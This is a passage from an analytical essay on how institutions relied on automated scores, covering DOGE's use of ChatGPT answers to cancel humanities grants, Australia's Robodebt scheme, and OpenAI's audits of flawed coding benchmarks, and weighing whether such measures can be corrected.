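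Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh likewise had control without understanding the humanities or the tool very well, while people who knew the grants could not stop them. McDonald received a spreadsheet of one-line reasons, much like the summary reports that Michels described, and nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of them. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but he also wrote, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

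The NEH's new aims came from the White House and DOGE, and there is little sign that the agency bent them to suit OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. But because Fox left DEI undefined, the output of OpenAI's model determined what counted as DEI. An institution can depend on a supplier in this way even if the supplier wants nothing from it and doesn't know about the decision.

Winner's prediction holds for the list, which grew because a loose question led ChatGPT to apply the DEI label to grants that the agency's staff had judged unrelated to DEI. But DOGE's near monopoly on information did not last. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has since published the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers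 with other court exhibits.

In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The grant recipients could contest the cancellations because they had professional associations and lawyers. They could not have known from the letters they received that ChatGPT was involved.

### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

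In the Dutch and Australian affairs, the officials responsible kept the measure for years, and the endowment's grants were questioned again only because people sued. But those who run a measure sometimes give it up voluntarily. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers used to compare models. For each problem, a model must fix a bug in a real program, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. Ordinary test programs, not AI, produce the score, but companies cared about it much as law schools cared about their rank.

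OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified. In 2024 it had software engineers check 1,699 problems from an older version of the test and kept 500 that seemed fair. It also used results on the test in deciding how capable, and therefore how risky, its models were. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score that February. The best result had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

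Its engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, including one that required a function name the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features the problem didn't describe.

About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the test, are faulty. If none of them could be solved honestly, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached almost 81 percent. Gains near that ceiling would increasingly come from models that had been trained on the answers. OpenAI found signs of this. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. The problems came from public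 code, which companies also use to train their models, so this could happen without anyone trying to cheat.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The company then audited that test too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

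This counts against Michels's prediction, because one of the groups that understood the measure best also exposed its faults. It is less reassuring that OpenAI, itself a competitor, was advising everyone else which test to use. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason, since leaked answers can inflate its rivals' scores. But the problems were public, so rivals could check the claim themselves.

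Correction was also easier because faulty tests hurt the companies that ran them. A test that rejects a correct solution lowers the developer's score, and the developer has engineers who can find out why. An Australian who got a wrong debt notice had no engineers to investigate it, and the department that sent it gained money from the mistake, at least on paper.

### Can institutions correct AI scores as they corrected other measures?

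Organizations have long had displaced goals, and many have recovered. Optimists can start from Gouldner's reply to Michels, that if leaders keep having to defeat democracy, people must keep rebuilding it. Gouldner was writing about who rules, but his argument also applies to an organization's purposes. Some of the California union branches went back to recruiting workers, many law schools stopped helping a magazine to rank them, and Robodebt ended in refunds.

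Optimists can also cite OpenAI's second audit as evidence that better AI makes bad measures easier to detect. Reviewing hundreds of programming problems in depth used to be too expensive, but AI agents now do much of the work. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, researchers working with AI agents identified 200 of the 731 problems as broken, while teams of human engineers identified 249. The agents missed some faults, but a public body could use similar tools to check thousands of scored decisions that it now never reviews. The royal commission also says, in a passage quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, that automation done well can make government services faster, cheaper and more accessible.

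Winner, drawing on Ellul, was more pessimistic. He wrote that once people judge everything by technical standards, only "an extraordinary act of will" can reopen the question of what they want. The Robodebt royal commission found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the scheme's harm. Pessimists can also point to three things that made past corrections possible. Offices worked slowly, so a bad rule did limited damage before somebody objected. Staff quietly bent rules that made no sense, as when Meyer and Rowan's teachers filed a lesson plan and taught something else. And some people remembered what a rule was for. All three may weaken if a machine produces and applies the scores.

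The evidence on speed favors the pessimists. The Australian department went from checking about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 notices a week. DOGE cancelled most of the endowment's grants about three weeks after its first meeting with the agency's leaders, and the final ruling came thirteen months later. An injunction in 2025 stopped the government from spending the money on something else. But the writer Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, had planned her book around a grant that would have ended in April 2026, a month before the ruling.

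Officials also had less informal discretion. Australian compliance officers who might once have telephoned an employer had instructions to send people to a website instead. McDonald could not quietly leave a grant off the list, because DOGE was sending the letters. Automation only partly explains McDonald's case, since DOGE could have overruled him with a handwritten list.

The argument about memory is weaker. Government lawyers in 2014 remembered that welfare law dealt with fortnights, and McDonald knew what his agency was for, but they lacked the power to act on what they knew. Memory might fade if an institution relied on scores for decades, and Human Services brought in many short-term workers who had probably never done the old checks. But Robodebt lasted about four years, which is too short to tell whether memory would fade.

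Each side also relies on a skewed sample. Historians mostly know about cases of goal displacement that somebody exposed, so the claim that institutions mostly corrected them leaves out the cases nobody noticed. Pessimists rely on scandals, but a scoring system that helps a benefits office find underpaid families rarely prompts an inquiry.

Automated scores can leave a record, which is an advantage over private judgment. Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers still exist, whereas an official who disliked a grant might have written nothing down. A record helps only if outsiders can obtain it, and in this case that took a lawsuit. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell people when they use automated decisions, explain them in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules. It also recommended a body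 to audit such systems. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle, but promised only to consider the auditing body and a new law on automated decisions.

Publishing the rules would have exposed the averaging almost at once, because anyone with irregular earnings could have checked the sums. It would reveal less about a language model, because no short rule explains each of its answers. An institution could still publish the question it asked the model, the answers, and how often its own experts disagreed with them. Staff had already marked many of the grants on Fox's list as unrelated to DEI, and publishing their judgments beside the list would have shown that disagreement.

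The optimists' inference is most reliable when the people hurt by a bad score can inspect it and make its owners respond, as AI developers could with a public test. The inference is much less reliable for a family that doesn't know it has a score.
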